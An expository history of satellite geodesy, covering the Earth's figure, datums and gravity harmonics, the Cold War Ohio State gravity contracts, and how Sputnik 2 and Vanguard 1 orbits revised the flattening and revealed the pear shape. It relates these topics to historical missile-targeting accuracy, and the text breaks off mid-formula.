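# Satellite geodesy, the shape of the Earth and missile targeting accuracy

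## The shape of the Earth and why a long-range missile needs it

Geodesy is the science of measuring the Earth's size and shape, the variations in its gravity, and the exact positions of points on its surface. For most of its history, surveyors did this from the ground, measuring angles and distances from hilltop to hilltop. Satellite geodesy, which began in 1958, uses orbits. The gravity of the whole Earth shapes a satellite's path, so anyone who tracks the satellite closely enough can work out the planet's shape and gravity from that path. Scientists did this with Sputnik 2, Vanguard 1 and later satellites, and published their results. In the same years, the United States and the Soviet Union were building intercontinental missiles, and they needed the same knowledge to aim them. How useful the published work was for aiming missiles depends on where in a missile's flight geodesy matters,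 and on how much of this knowledge ground surveys had already supplied by 1957.

### The ellipsoid and the geoid

Isaac Newton argued on theoretical grounds that the Earth must be flatter at the poles. If so, its surface curves more gently towards the poles, and a traveller there has to go further north to change latitude by one degree. French surveyors at first disagreed. The astronomer Cassini measured a line from Dunkirk to the Spanish border and found that a degree was shorter in the north, which implied an egg-shaped Earth. According to *Geodesy for the Layman* (1984), an introductory manual from the US military's Defense Mapping Agency, the French Academy of Sciences sent one expedition to Peru in 1735 and another to Lapland to settle the dispute, and their measurements confirmed Newton's view.

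The mathematical figure that fits such an Earth is an ellipsoid, the solid formed by rotating an ellipse about its shorter axis. Surveyors cannot calculate on real hills and valleys, so they use a smooth *reference ellipsoid* instead. Two numbers define it: the equatorial radius, *a*, and the *flattening*, *f* = (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *b* is the polar radius. The modern value of *f* is about 1/298.3, which makes the polar radius about 21 kilometres shorter than the equatorial one. On a globe a metre across, the two radii would differ by less than two millimetres.

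Geodesists derived their ellipsoids from whatever surveys they had, and the results disagreed. The manual lists a dozen or so, among them these:

| Ellipsoid | Equatorial radius (metres) | Flattening | Region of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest (1830) | 6,377,276 | 1/300.80 | India |
| Bessel (1841) | 6,377,397 | 1/299.15 | Japan |
| Clarke (1866) | 6,378,206 | 1/294.98 | North America |
| International (1924) | 6,378,388 | 1/297 | Europe |
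| Krasovsky (1940) | 6,378,245 | 1/298.3 | Soviet Union |

The radii differ by up to 1,100 metres. Of the five, the 1940 Soviet figure has the flattening closest to the value later measured with satellites.

No ellipsoid fits the Earth exactly, because rock of different densities is spread unevenly through it. The *geoid*, which accounts for this unevenness, is the surface of equal gravity potential that mean sea level follows, continued under the land. *Earth's Shape, Sea Level, and the Geoid* (Meyer, 2021) traces the idea to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who described it as the shape the oceans would take if nothing disturbed them. Gravity acts at right angles to the geoid everywhere. The geoid lies up to about 100 metres above or below the best-fitting ellipsoid, depending on the region.

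Surveyors level their instruments with a bubble or a plumb line, both of which depend on gravity. The instrument therefore stands perpendicular to the geoid, while the calculation assumes that it stands perpendicular to the ellipsoid. The angle between the plumb line and the perpendicular to the ellipsoid is called the *deflection of the vertical*. A mountain range increases it by pulling the plumb bob slightly towards itself. In flat country the angle is usually less than 10 seconds of arc, but a second of latitude covers about 31 metres of ground, so a surveyor who takes a latitude from the stars with the plumb line 10 seconds out will be wrong by roughly 300 metres relative to the ellipsoid.

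### Datums

Before surveyors can use an ellipsoid to give the position of a town, they have to fix it to the ground at a chosen point. The result is a *datum*, to which all positions in their network refer. According to *Geodesy for the Layman*, the later online edition of the manual, published after the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA) took it over, the simplest method is to pick a station near the middle of the network, observe its latitude and longitude from the stars, and adopt those values uncorrected. In effect, the surveyors assume that the geoid and the ellipsoid coincide at that station and that the deflection there is zero. A better method uses many stations and chooses the fit that makes their deflections as small as possible overall.

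Either way, the centre of the ellipsoid ends up some distance from the centre of the Earth, and each country's ellipsoid is off by a different amount in a different direction. This does no harm to a national map, but it means that one place has several correct latitudes and longitudes. The makers of GPS Utility, a mapping program, give an example in the English Channel. On the datum used in Great Britain, the spot is at 49°59.9647′ north, 0°59.9126′ west. On the European Datum of 1950, it is at 50°00.0553′ north, 0°59.9167′ west. A navigator who plotted the British figures on a chart drawn to the European datum would put the spot about 170 metres too far south. *Myths about coordinate systems*, published by Britain's mapping agency, the Ordnance Survey, says that systems in everyday use can disagree by more than 200 metres without any of them being wrong.

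Surveyors can compare the points that two overlapping networks share and work out a correction. Without shared points, according to NIMA, nobody can accurately compute a distance or direction from a point in one network to a point in the other, however good each network is internally.

### Gravity as a sum of harmonics

Positions are half of the subject, and gravity is the other half. Geodesists describe gravity through its potential, which is the energy per kilogram that gravity would release in drawing a body in from far away; the steepness of the potential gives the strength of the pull. For a perfectly round and uniform Earth the potential at distance *r* from the centre is simply *GM*/*r*, where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* the Earth's mass. For the real Earth they add corrections. Leaving out changes with longitude, the sum reads

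*U* = (*GM*/*r*) [1 − *J*₂ (*a*/*r*)² *P*₂(sin φ) − *J*₃ (*a*/*r*)³ *P*₃(sin φ) − …]

where φ is the latitude. *P*₂ and *P*₃ are fixed patterns, the same for any planet: *P*₂(sin φ) = (3 sin²φ − 1)/2 and *P*₃(sin φ) = (5 sin³φ − 3 sin φ)/2. They divide the globe into bands parallel to the equator, hence the name *zonal harmonics*. The numbers *J*₂, *J*₃ and so on give the strength of each pattern for the Earth in particular, and they have to come from measurement. There is no *J*₁, because the sum starts from the Earth's centre of mass and a first term would only shift that centre.

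*J*₂ measures the equatorial bulge. Its pattern is identical north and south of the equator, with extra mass around the middle and a shortage at the poles, like a ball that someone has pressed between two hands. It is hundreds of times larger than any of the other coefficients. It is also tied to the flattening, to a good approximation by

*J*₂ ≈ (2*f* − *m*)/3

where *m* is the ratio of centrifugal force to gravity at the equator, about 1/290. Whoever measures *J*₂ therefore has the flattening as well, without surveying a single degree of latitude on the ground.

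*J*₃ measures the difference between north and south. Its pattern changes sign at the equator, with one pole slightly raised and the other slightly lowered, and a weaker opposite effect in the middle latitudes. On Earth, the north pole is the raised one. Newspapers described the result as a "pear-shaped" Earth. The Defense Mapping Agency treats the pear shape as one of the undulations of the geoid and does not change the ellipsoid to include it.

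Each further term in the formula carries a higher power of *a*/*r*, so it fades faster with height. At orbital altitude, broad features such as the bulge and the pear still affect a satellite strongly, while the pull of a single mountain has almost disappeared. Satellites are therefore good for measuring the broad pattern. An instrument on the ground detects the mountain clearly, but estimating the broad pattern from the ground requires thousands of readings from all over the world.

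### Where geodesy enters a missile's flight

The engines of a long-range ballistic missile burn for a few minutes. The warhead then coasts along a path that is roughly part of an orbit that intersects the ground. Its course is largely settled once the engines stop, so errors in the data used to plan the flight become errors in where it lands.

The most obvious of these errors is the *geodetic error*, the error in the known position of the target relative to the launch site. Even a perfectly guided weapon will miss if the target is not where the map puts it. Cloud (2000) makes this point in *Crossing the Olentangy River*, a history of Cold War geodesy, and complains that the best-known study of missile accuracy, Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), deals almost entirely with guidance instruments. Bomber crews could make up for small errors in their charts, but a ballistic missile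 of the 1950s had no crew to correct its aim by sight. Height also matters, because maps measure it from sea level (the geoid), and the Defense Mapping Agency notes that geodetic data for missiles need a correction for the gap between the geoid and the ellipsoid.

An inertial guidance system, which works out its own motion from gyroscopes and accelerometers, also needs the correct vertical at launch. It can find the plumb line from gravity, but planners compute the flight on an ellipsoid, and the perpendicular to the ellipsoid can differ from the plumb line. If nobody has measured this angle, called the deflection of the vertical, at the launch site, the system's frame of reference starts out tilted by that amount. Cloud calls the deflection "absolutely indispensable to aiming ICBMs", the intercontinental ballistic missiles. It is a local quantity, though, which a country can measure around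 its own fixed launch sites with star sights and gravity readings. The broad harmonics that the first satellites revealed would have added little there.

The last way the Earth's shape affects a missile is through gravity during free flight. The equatorial bulge pulls a coasting warhead off the path it would follow around a perfect sphere, and smaller irregularities alter the path further. Planners have to compute these effects in advance from a model of the gravity field. The error in that model is called the *geophysical error*. Satellite tracking bears directly on this error because a coasting warhead and a satellite move under the same forces.

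The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is the *circular error probable*, or CEP, the radius of the circle, centred on the aim point, within which planners expect half the warheads to fall. CEP describes scatter, whereas an error in the target's position moves the aim point itself, so a second missile fired with the same data repeats the error. In 1959 the US Air Force nevertheless combined the two in one figure. *Geodetic Control Gains Importance as Missile Accuracy Is Increased*, a secret article from that March's *Air Intelligence Digest* which the CIA later released, squares the missile's own error and the geodetic error, adds them, and takes the square root. The smaller error therefore adds little to the total. Geodesy could seem unimportant while missiles were inaccurate, but it became more important as guidance improved.

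### What ground surveys had achieved by 1957

Surveyors could already measure distances within a continent accurately, mainly by triangulation. They carefully measured one side of a triangle and its angles, computed the other two sides, and used those as the starting sides of further triangles. The best networks were accurate to at least one part in 100,000, or 10 metres in 1,000 kilometres. But triangulation needs a line of sight between stations, so it stopped at the coast. Miller (2017) writes in *How the U.S. Air Force Mapped the World* that in the middle of the twentieth century people knew the exact distance from Paris to Rome but not from Paris to New York.

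By 1940 every technically advanced nation had its own geodetic system. Neighbours seldom shared one because, according to NIMA, common datums went against each country's military interests. For its first 150 years, the civilian survey of the United States carried out geodetic surveys only inside the country, according to NOAA's *Entering the Space Age*. After the Second World War geodesists merged many national networks into a few large blocks, chiefly the North American, European and Tokyo datums, while the Soviet Union used its own Pulkovo datum of 1942. Each block still used an ellipsoid fitted to one part of the world.

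The US Air Force was trying to connect surveys across the oceans by radio. In the HIRAN system, an aircraft flew between two ground stations and timed signals to each to measure the distance between them, up to 500 miles. Crews could repeat this from island to island to cross the sea. The CIA's *Basic Elements of the Geodetic Problem*, a declassified annex from about 1960, put the uncertainty of the link from North America to Europe at plus or minus 240 feet (73 metres), and ruled out any HIRAN link between the Tokyo and North American datums. Geodesists also tried timing solar eclipses and photographing the moon against the stars, but neither method gave useful results. Even with a good radio link, errors accumulated along the chain, and the datums at its two ends still had different centres.

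Gravity measurements offered another method. In 1849 the mathematician George Gabriel Stokes published a formula that gives the height of the geoid at any point from gravity measurements, and in the 1920s the Dutch geodesist Felix Vening Meinesz added one for the deflection of the vertical. Both refer their results to the Earth's true centre, which no national datum could do. Both also need gravity readings from all over the globe, and oceans cover more than 70 per cent of it. Gravity could not be measured reliably at sea until Vening Meinesz built a pendulum apparatus that worked in a submerged submarine. Even then, as Cloud remarks, the work required access to a submarine, and the first gravity meters on surface ships, in the 1950s, were only moderately accurate.

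The military already knew the flattening to within about half a per cent, judging by the difference between the International ellipsoid and the modern value. By 1957 the Air Force also had its own world system, built from ground data. That year, according to the *Air Intelligence Digest* article, it began issuing data sheets that placed launch sites and targets on a single datum. The weak points were the ties across oceans, the position of each datum relative to the Earth's centre, and the gravity field over the sea. Satellites could help with these because they pass over oceans and frontiers and orbit the Earth's centre of mass.

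The first scientific satellites flew under the International Geophysical Year, a programme of coordinated observation that ran from July 1957 to December 1958 and involved scientists from dozens of countries. Although the programme was cooperative, *Data Crunching in the International Geophysical Year 1957-58* describes a rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that was sharpest over satellites, including their launches and radio frequencies.

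## The Ohio State gravity contract and its wording, 1947 to 1953

For ten years before Sputnik, the US military paid geodesists to fill the gaps in geodetic data over the oceans and behind the Soviet frontier. Much of this work took place at Ohio State University in Columbus. The geodesists there wanted to publish and work with foreign colleagues, while the Air Force wanted information about particular places in the Soviet Union. Between 1951 and 1953, the two sides negotiated a contract that gave each most of what it wanted, largely by changing a few words.

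### Captured surveys

In late 1944 the US Army sent Major Floyd Hough, a geodesist, to Europe with about twenty specialists to seize German maps, survey data and instruments. The Hough Team followed the front from city to city. On 17 April 1945, in a warehouse at Saalfeld in central Germany, it found the German army's main store of maps and survey records. The town lay in the future Soviet zone, so Hough borrowed trucks and small planes to start emptying the warehouse. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Untold Story of the Secret Mission to Seize Nazi Map Data*, his men had moved 250 tons out of the region by 1 June, and they shipped the best 90 tons to Washington. They were still moving material on 1 July, the day before Soviet troops took over.

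The records covered more than a dozen European countries and included Soviet survey data that the Germans had captured. Hough estimated that 95 per cent of the material was new to the US military. Cloud adds that it contained surveys across Eurasia for the route of the Trans-Siberian Railway. The Army now had ground positions deep inside the Soviet Union, which American surveyors could not enter.

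*Capturing the Complex Histories of German World War II Captured Maps* (2021) describes how the Army Map Service gave captured German maps to research libraries across the United States after the war. Cloud, in *American Cartographic Transformations during the Cold War*, notes that professional journals discussed much of the mapping material, while many other parts of the captured material stayed restricted.

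Hough also took charge of a group of German geodesists under Erwin Gigas, moved them to Bamberg in the American zone, and had them merge the surveys of central Europe into one network. The continent then had some twenty datums, and positions for the same border point could differ by up to 700 metres. Once the Bamberg work was under way, Hough proposed extending it to the rest of Europe. He described the negotiations in *European First Order Triangulation and Its Adjustment* (Hough, 1949). When delegates from twelve nations met in Paris in October 1947, those whose countries had suffered under German occupation refused to let the Bamberg group handle their surveys, even under Allied control. Hough's agency, the Army Map Service, then offered to do the work in Washington under a contract with the International Association of Geodesy, and by August 1948 every continental country in western and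 northern Europe had agreed. The work produced the European Datum of 1950.

### A laboratory in Columbus

Ohio State's part in this began with George Harding, a professor of civil engineering who had spent the war in military mapping and landed in Normandy as map officer of the US First Army. In 1937 he and two colleagues had asked the university for an institute of geodesy, but it refused. In 1947 the Army Air Force, whose research centre at Wright Field was near Columbus, gave him a contract for surveying and mapping research, classified Secret. He opened the Mapping and Charting Research Laboratory in wartime barracks across the river from the main campus. By his own figures, the laboratory brought in more than $1.2 million in its first five years.

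One of its earliest projects was a systematic study of Russian maps and surveys, possibly including some of Hough's. Nicolai Bobrovnikoff, a Russian émigré who taught astrophysics at the university, did most of the reading. The project was unclassified until its sponsors classified it Secret in March 1948. The next month, Harding wrote that the quality and amount of "geodetic and astronomical data" far exceeded the original estimates, and that the results were going to the Army Map Service and the CIA as well as the Air Force.

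The laboratory also tried to measure distance across an ocean, using the solar eclipse of 8 and 9 May 1948, whose track ran from Burma through China, Korea and Japan to Alaska's Aleutian Islands. Observers at stations along an eclipse's track record the exact moment when the moon is centred in front of the sun. Astronomers know how fast the moon's shadow moves, so the time difference between two stations gives the distance between them. The shadow covers more than half a kilometre of ground each second, so a timing error of a tenth of a second makes the distance wrong by at least 50 metres.

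Teams from the laboratory went to observe the eclipse with help from the Army, Navy and Air Force. A few days after the eclipse, the photographic laboratory at Wright-Patterson base reported that a measured line from Asia to the Aleutians would connect the surveys of two continents, and that the data would be "most useful in the firing of long range guided missiles". Rain spoiled the observations in China, and eclipse timing never produced a connection that geodesists could use.

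Harding wanted students as well as contracts, and his proposal to the university listed guided-missile research, civil aviation and polar mapping among the reasons for teaching geodesy. He argued that such basic research needed an academic setting. The trustees approved an Institute of Geodesy, Photogrammetry (measurement from photographs) and Cartography in November 1950. According to Cloud, the laboratory and the institute were together the first place in the western hemisphere to grant graduate degrees in geodesy. Harding recruited Weikko Heiskanen, a Finn whom colleagues considered one of the two greatest living geodesists, to lead the scientific work.

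### The world gravity proposal

Heiskanen wanted to map the geoid of the whole Earth from gravity readings and then shift every national datum to fit it. The tool was the formula that Stokes had published a century earlier:

*N* = (*R*/4πγ) ∫ Δ*g* *S*(ψ) dσ

Here *N* is the height of the geoid above the ellipsoid at the chosen point, *R* the Earth's mean radius and γ its average gravity. Δ*g* is the gravity anomaly, the difference between measured gravity and the gravity predicted from the ellipsoid. The integral adds up the anomalies over every patch dσ of the globe, each weighted by *S*(ψ), which depends on the angle ψ between that patch and the chosen point. Vening Meinesz's companion formula for the deflection of the vertical uses the rate at which *S* changes with ψ, which gives nearby readings even more influence. A good value for the deflection at a Russian town therefore requires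 dense readings around the town and at least sparse readings across the rest of the world. Heiskanen processed the readings using isostasy, the hypothesis that differences in the density of the rock below balance the weight of mountains and oceans. The first satellite results would later undermine this hypothesis.

The deflections had an obvious military use, though Cloud does not state it explicitly. Planners who knew the deflection at a place could correct a latitude and longitude taken there from the stars, so that the position referred to an ellipsoid centred on the Earth. They could then compute the line from a launch site in America to a target in Russia without a chain of surveys across the sea. Bobrovnikoff was collecting old Russian surveys, which contained positions taken from the stars. In 1950 W. O. Byrd of the laboratory's staff had already written a technical report on firing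 missiles without first reducing the world's surveys to one datum.

In 1951 the laboratory and the institute asked for $150,000 a year for three years in *A Preliminary Proposal for the Immediate Assembling, Processing, and Utilization of World Gravity Data*. Their first stated aim was to find the Earth's size accurately and put all the world's surveys on one datum. They also offered astronomers better baselines for measuring distances in space, and geophysicists much new knowledge about the Earth's crust. Between these they listed a more direct way of finding the distances and directions of long lines, which they called essential to certain kinds of long-range missile navigation.

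They proposed to gather readings from "every possible known and available source in the world", including government agencies, scientific institutes, private exploration companies and intelligence agencies. For the oceans, they suggested that Navy submarines on practice cruises carry observers with Vening Meinesz's pendulum apparatus.

The Office of Naval Research had been paying for gravity measurements on land and sea for some years. The proposal said it would be presumptuous to state too positively why, but added that the Navy might have "glimpsed something of possible military value".

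### Rewording the contract

The Air Force Cambridge Research Center, which handled the proposal, offered less money for a smaller project and wanted the contract classified Confidential. Its draft set the scientists three tasks. They would collect gravity data from all sources, with particular effort on Eurasia. They would find the best methods of turning those data into geoid heights and deflections. Then they would map the deflections in Eurasia east of a line through Leningrad, Moscow and Stalingrad.

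That line roughly follows the limit of the German advance in 1941 and 1942. German surveyors had worked on the near side of it, so the captured records were probably best there, and gravity may have seemed the way to cover the territory beyond. This is a guess from the map, as the letters Cloud quotes give no reason for the choice.

Paul Pepper, the laboratory's research coordinator, replied for the scientists. In November 1951 he objected that the budget was too low, and said they could begin with Eurasia only if they could expect later funding to widen the work towards the original plan. In December 1952 he wrote that the programme needed help from many foreign nationals, and that the laboratory could not get enough of it if the project kept a high classification. He asked the Air Force to remove Eurasia and the three cities from the statement of work. He also proposed that reports covering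 wide areas be unclassified, even if they included some data on high-priority regions, and that any report or letter singling out those regions be Confidential.

On 17 March 1953 the Air Force issued a supplement that raised the first year's award by $60,000 and changed the wording as follows.

| Task | Air Force's first wording | Wording of March 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Where to seek the most data | "the Eurasiatic continent" | "areas designated by the Contracting Officer" |
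| Where to map deflections | "Eurasia east of the line Leningrad–Moscow–Stalingrad" | "specific priorities of areas as designated by the Project Officer" |

An Air Force officer could now name the same places in a separate instruction, and the new text did not prevent the scientists from doing what the old text had described. Cloud found no disagreement between the parties at any stage about what the work was.

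Both sides benefited. The scientists got more money and could ask colleagues abroad for readings under a contract that mentioned no Soviet city. The contract also let an officer designate any area, even the whole world, which removed a geographical limit the scientists had disliked from the start. The Air Force kept control of the priorities and gained access to foreign data that it could not have obtained through a visibly secret project. In return, it accepted that the general results would be published and that Soviet geodesists could read them. Ohio State's gravity contracts continued for the rest of the century, and their data later went into the World Geodetic System.

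### What the wording hid

Cloud reads the exchange as a plan "to disguise the contract objectives", and regards it as typical of how the earth sciences worked in the Cold War. Pepper's letter supports this reading, since he asked for the place names to be removed and offered the same work without them. The idea had a precedent at Ohio State in 1946, when the chemist Wallace Brode, soon to become the CIA's first director of scientific intelligence, urged replacing an Army contract there with a Navy one. The Navy's terms would let scientists design their own research and pass results privately to the military, and the university foundation that held the contract would not learn what they had found.

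The openness of 1953 was partly a technical requirement, not only a disguise. Pepper's argument about foreign help was true, even if it also served other purposes, because Stokes's formula needs gravity readings from the whole globe and no single country had them. The Air Force's reasons for agreeing are harder to judge, because Cloud reconstructed the negotiation from the university's files and quotes the Air Force's terms but none of its internal discussion.

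The military also did not conceal that it was paying for geodesy. Science News' *Solar Eclipse to Help Accurate Mapping of Earth* (1948) appeared more than two months before the May eclipse. Time's *Maps & Moon Shadow* reported that Air Force and Navy scientists were setting out for the February 1952 eclipse, partly to correct their maps and charts. Before the June 1954 eclipse, the Cambridge centre, which also held the gravity contract, announced that it would fund and transport civilian observers from the United States and abroad. Time's *Strategic Eclipse* compared the organisation of the effort to that of a major bombing raid. The new wording concealed only which part of the world the Air Force cared about most.

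How much a foreign contributor could have known therefore depends on what he was giving and to whom. When the Belgians asked the Hough Team for help in microfilming survey data and secret lists of artillery coordinates, Hough had an extra copy sent to Washington without telling them, according to Smithsonian magazine. The governments that joined the European adjustment knew that a US Army agency had taken on the work, and they had shown that they could refuse a partner they distrusted. But their commission described the purpose as scientific, and when Hough read a paper to American map-makers in 1949, he openly mentioned the Army's "geodetic intelligence team" and said nothing about missiles.

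A geodesist who sent gravity readings to Heiskanen in 1953 could learn from a news magazine that the US Air Force paid for such research. He could also work out why, since the gravity proposal had inferred the same purpose from the Navy's spending on gravity surveys. He had no way to learn about the line through Leningrad, Moscow and Stalingrad. There seems to be no record of what such contributors believed, and some may have preferred not to ask. Because the contract named no places, they could help map the world's gravity without putting their names to a project about Soviet targets. That probably mattered in Finland, which bordered the Soviet Union and where Heiskanen had been running two institutes.

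Soviet geodesists were probably not fooled. At a conference in Toronto in 1957, colleagues introduced Hough to a Soviet delegate, who told him, "We have heard a lot about you, Mr. Hough." Life magazine printed the story the following year, along with an account of what his team had taken from Germany.

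## What the orbits of Sputnik 2 and Vanguard 1 revealed, 1958 to 1959

In 1957, Heiskanen's programme at Ohio State was still far from having the gravity readings it needed from every ocean. A satellite crosses the oceans many times a day. The first two that geodesists could use were Sputnik 2, which the Soviet Union launched in November 1957, and Vanguard 1, a ball 16 centimetres across, which the United States launched on 17 March 1958. American Spacecraft's *Vanguard Flight Summary* lists finding the shape of the Earth as one of Vanguard 1's main purposes.

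Geodesists expected the method to work, but few people expected it to reveal anything new. A. H. Cook, a physicist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, notes in *The Contribution of Observations of Satellites to the Determination of the Earth's Gravitational Potential* (1963) that Blitzer and colleagues had shown in 1956 how the flattening would change an orbit. In *Satellite Geodesy*, a 1965 review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Guier recalls a general belief that the Earth's size, shape and gravity were already known well enough. Within a year of Vanguard 1's launch, its orbit had shown that the equatorial bulge was smaller than textbooks stated and that the northern and southern hemispheres did not match.

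### How an orbit measures gravity

A satellite above the atmosphere of a perfectly round, uniform Earth would repeat the same ellipse for ever, in a plane fixed relative to the stars. The equatorial bulge changes the pull of gravity by about one part in a thousand, and the other irregularities by about one part in a million. Cook explains that nobody could measure such small changes directly from a satellite's acceleration, because the main pull and irregular air drag swamp them. But some of their effects accumulate. If an orbit turns a few hundredths of a degree less each day than the textbook value implies, it will be degrees out of place after a few months, which an observer can detect with simple instruments.

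The bulge pulls a satellite slightly towards the plane of the equator, which means southwards while it is north of the equator and northwards while it is south. Because the satellite is moving fast, this sideways pull swings the whole plane of the orbit round the Earth's axis instead of bringing it down to the equator, much as gravity makes a leaning top swing round rather than fall over. If the satellite travels eastwards, the plane swings to the west. Astronomers track the swing at the *ascending node*, the point where the satellite crosses the equator on its way north, and write the node's longitude among the stars as Ω.

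Both halves of the orbit add to this swing, because the bulge is the same north and south of the equator. A pattern with opposite signs in the two hemispheres, like the one *J*₃ measures, turns the plane one way in the north and the other way in the south. These turns cancel over months, leaving only a slow oscillation. The even-numbered harmonics (*J*₂, *J*₄ and so on) can therefore be calculated from the steady drift, and the odd ones (*J*₃, *J*₅) from the slow oscillation. Features that vary with longitude pass under the orbit as the Earth turns, so most of their effect cancels within a day.

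To a first approximation, the drift of the plane is

dΩ/dt = −(3/2) *n* *J*₂ (*R*/*p*)² cos *i*

The minus sign means that the orbital plane drifts westward. Here *n* is the satellite's average angular speed round its orbit, *i* is the inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator, and *R* is the Earth's equatorial radius. (Surveyors call this radius *a*, as in the formulas for the ellipsoid, but here *a* is half the long axis of the orbit, as in astronomy.) The length *p* equals *a*(1 − *e*²), where *e* is the eccentricity, which measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle. The drift is fastest for low orbits close to the equator and zero for orbits over the poles, where cos *i* = 0.

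Vanguard 1's first orbit took it from 653 kilometres above the surface at perigee, the lowest point, to 3,967 kilometres at the highest. Adding the Earth's radius gives *a* = 8,688 kilometres, *e* = 0.19 and *p* = 8,372 kilometres. One revolution took 134 minutes, so the satellite covered about 3,869° a day. Its inclination was 34°. With the modern value of *J*₂ the formula becomes

dΩ/dt = −1.5 × 3,869° × 0.001083 × (6,378/8,372)² × cos 34° ≈ −3.02° a day

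At that rate the plane turns through a full circle in about four months.

The International ellipsoid of 1924 had a flattening of 1/297, which corresponds to a *J*₂ of about 0.001092. A flattening of 1/298.3 lowers *J*₂ to about 0.001082. The flattening changes by less than half a per cent, but *J*₂ changes by 0.9 per cent because the relation between them subtracts a fixed amount for the centrifugal force. The drift also changes by 0.9 per cent, or 0.027° a day, which adds up to 0.8° after a month and 10° after a year, more than 1,100 kilometres on the equator. The Minitrack radio network, which followed Vanguard 1, measured directions to about two minutes of arc, or a thirtieth of a degree, so observers would soon have noticed errors in an orbit predicted from the old flattening.

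### A smaller bulge

Emil Buchar, an astronomer at the Technical University in Prague, needed very little equipment to measure the drift of Sputnik 2's node. He used 33 visual sightings that observers in Czechoslovakia made between 7 December 1957 and 21 March 1958. His paper in *Nature*, reprinted in NASA's *Satellite Geodesy 1958-1964* (1966), gives the drift on 22 January as 2.9007° a day westward, with an uncertainty of 0.0046°. For that orbit, the formula above gives 2.90° a day with the modern *J*₂ and 2.92° with the old flattening. Over the 104 days of sightings, the two predictions differ by about 2.6°, and Buchar could place the node to 0.2°.

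The work was complicated by air drag, because Sputnik 2 flew low. As the orbit shrank, the drift sped up from about 2.7° to 3.2° a day, a far larger change than the one Buchar was looking for. He therefore had to know the size of the orbit at a definite moment. He also had to know its inclination, where an error of 0.03° alters *J*₂ by 0.1 per cent. His first result was a flattening of 1/(297.7 ± 0.3). When he included four more determinations of the orbit's size and shape, he got 1/(297.4 ± 0.2), which is further from the modern value and understates the error. He called his results preliminary. American Spacecraft's *Deepening Perspective*, a chapter of NASA history, credits him with 1/(297.90 ± 0.18), perhaps from a second paper published in a Prague journal the same year.

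In England, Desmond King-Hele and R. H. Merson analysed the same satellite. King-Hele was a mathematician who, according to Royal Society's *Dr Desmond King-Hele FRS*, worked for forty years at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, a government research centre. They too found that the node moved more slowly than ground measurements of gravity implied. A single satellite's node could not settle the value of *J*₂, though, because *J*₄ also contributes to the drift. Each satellite gives one equation of the form

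*c*₂*J*₂ + *c*₄*J*₄ + *c*₆*J*₆ + … = observed drift

in which the known factors *c* depend mainly on the inclination. Cook got round the difficulty in 1958 by using gravity readings from the ground as well, and arrived at a *J*₂ of about 0.001083. Vanguard 1, at 34°, then supplied a second equation to set beside Sputnik 2's at 65°, and the American satellite Explorer 4, at 50°, supplied a third. In 1959 King-Hele and Merson solved the three together. In millionths, they found *J*₂ = 1083.0 ± 0.2, *J*₄ = −1.3 ± 0.2 and *J*₆ = −0.1 ± 1.5, so the last was too small for them to detect.

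The American groups used Vanguard 1, whose high orbit avoided most of the drag. The US Army Map Service obtained a flattening of 1/298.38 ± 0.07, and a group at the Naval Research Laboratory obtained almost the same value. In 1959 John O'Keefe, Ann Eckels and R. K. Squires of the new space agency NASA separated *J*₂ from *J*₄ with this one satellite by using the motion of its perigee as well as its node. They put *J*₂ at 1082.5 ± 0.1 millionths and *J*₄ at −1.7 ± 0.1.

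| Analysis | Satellites | Reciprocal of the flattening |
|---|---|---|
| International ellipsoid, 1924 | none | 297 |
| Buchar, 1958 | Sputnik 2 | 297.4 ± 0.2 |
| Army Map Service, 1958 | Vanguard 1 | 298.38 ± 0.07 |
| King-Hele and Merson, 1959 | Sputnik 2, Vanguard 1, Explorer 4 | 298.2 (calculated from their *J*₂) |
| O'Keefe, Eckels and Squires, 1959 | Vanguard 1 | 298.3 (calculated from their *J*₂) |

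Cook lists a Harvard announcement card of 24 June 1958 among the first reports of the flattening found from satellite orbits. On 12 July, *Science News* ran the headline *Satellites Show Earth Not so Flat as Thought*. The value was not new to Soviet surveyors, whose Krasovsky ellipsoid already used it.

Although the Army Map Service and the Naval Research Laboratory were military organisations, they published the value for the Earth's flattening. They probably could not have kept it secret, because neither superpower could hide a satellite from the countries it passed over. Buchar had come within one unit of the correct denominator of the flattening with three dozen sightings from a single small country. Cook remarks that most of the early discoveries, and the most important ones, came from relatively simple instruments, because observers can find the motion of the node from one site.

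### The pear-shaped Earth

The second discovery required better data. In the summer of 1958, according to Time's *Earth's Bulges*, Eckels noticed that Vanguard 1 sometimes ran slightly ahead of its predicted motion and sometimes slightly behind. She, O'Keefe and Squires traced the irregularity to the shape of the orbit. In a short paper in *Science* on 27 February 1959, they reported that the eccentricity rose and fell by 0.00042 ± 0.00003 around a mean of roughly 0.19. The data covered 240 days, or three cycles of about 80 days each. The eccentricity was greatest when the perigee lay in the northern hemisphere.

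Air drag also changes the eccentricity, so they first had to remove its effect. Most of the drag acts near perigee, where the air is thickest, and it lowers the apogee while leaving the perigee distance almost unchanged. The shortening of the orbital period gives the change in *a*, and the change in *e* follows from that. For Vanguard 1 this correction was small. Sputnik 2 lost height so fast and unevenly that nobody could have detected the oscillation in its orbit.

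The period of 80 days was the main clue. The bulge turns the orbit within its own plane as well as swinging the plane round, so the perigee moves steadily along the orbit at a rate of

dω/dt = (3/4) *n* *J*₂ (*R*/*p*)² (4 − 5 sin² *i*)

where ω is the angle from the ascending node to the perigee. For Vanguard 1 this comes to about 4.4° a day, or one full turn in 81 days. The eccentricity was therefore changing in step with the position of the perigee, and whatever caused the change had opposite effects north and south of the equator.

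O'Keefe, Eckels and Squires then ruled out the other possible causes. The even harmonics are the same in both hemispheres, so they could not produce an effect that changed sign. The harmonics that depend on longitude are also the same in both, apart from a shift in longitude. Among the odd zonal harmonics, there is no *J*₁, and those of high degree have little effect at the satellite's height. That left the third harmonic, "with a possible contribution from the fifth".

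They found that the third harmonic changes gravity at the surface by up to 4.7 ± 0.4 milligals (a milligal is about a millionth of normal gravity), which corresponds to an undulation of 15 metres in the geoid. In the notation used here, *J*₃ is about −2.4 millionths, and the minus sign means that the stem of the pear is at the North Pole.

### How 15 metres move an orbit by kilometres

Guier gives the approximate size of the oscillation in eccentricity as

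(*J*₃/2*J*₂)(*R*/*a*) sin *i*

ignoring the sign. For Vanguard 1 and the *J*₃ of 1959, this is

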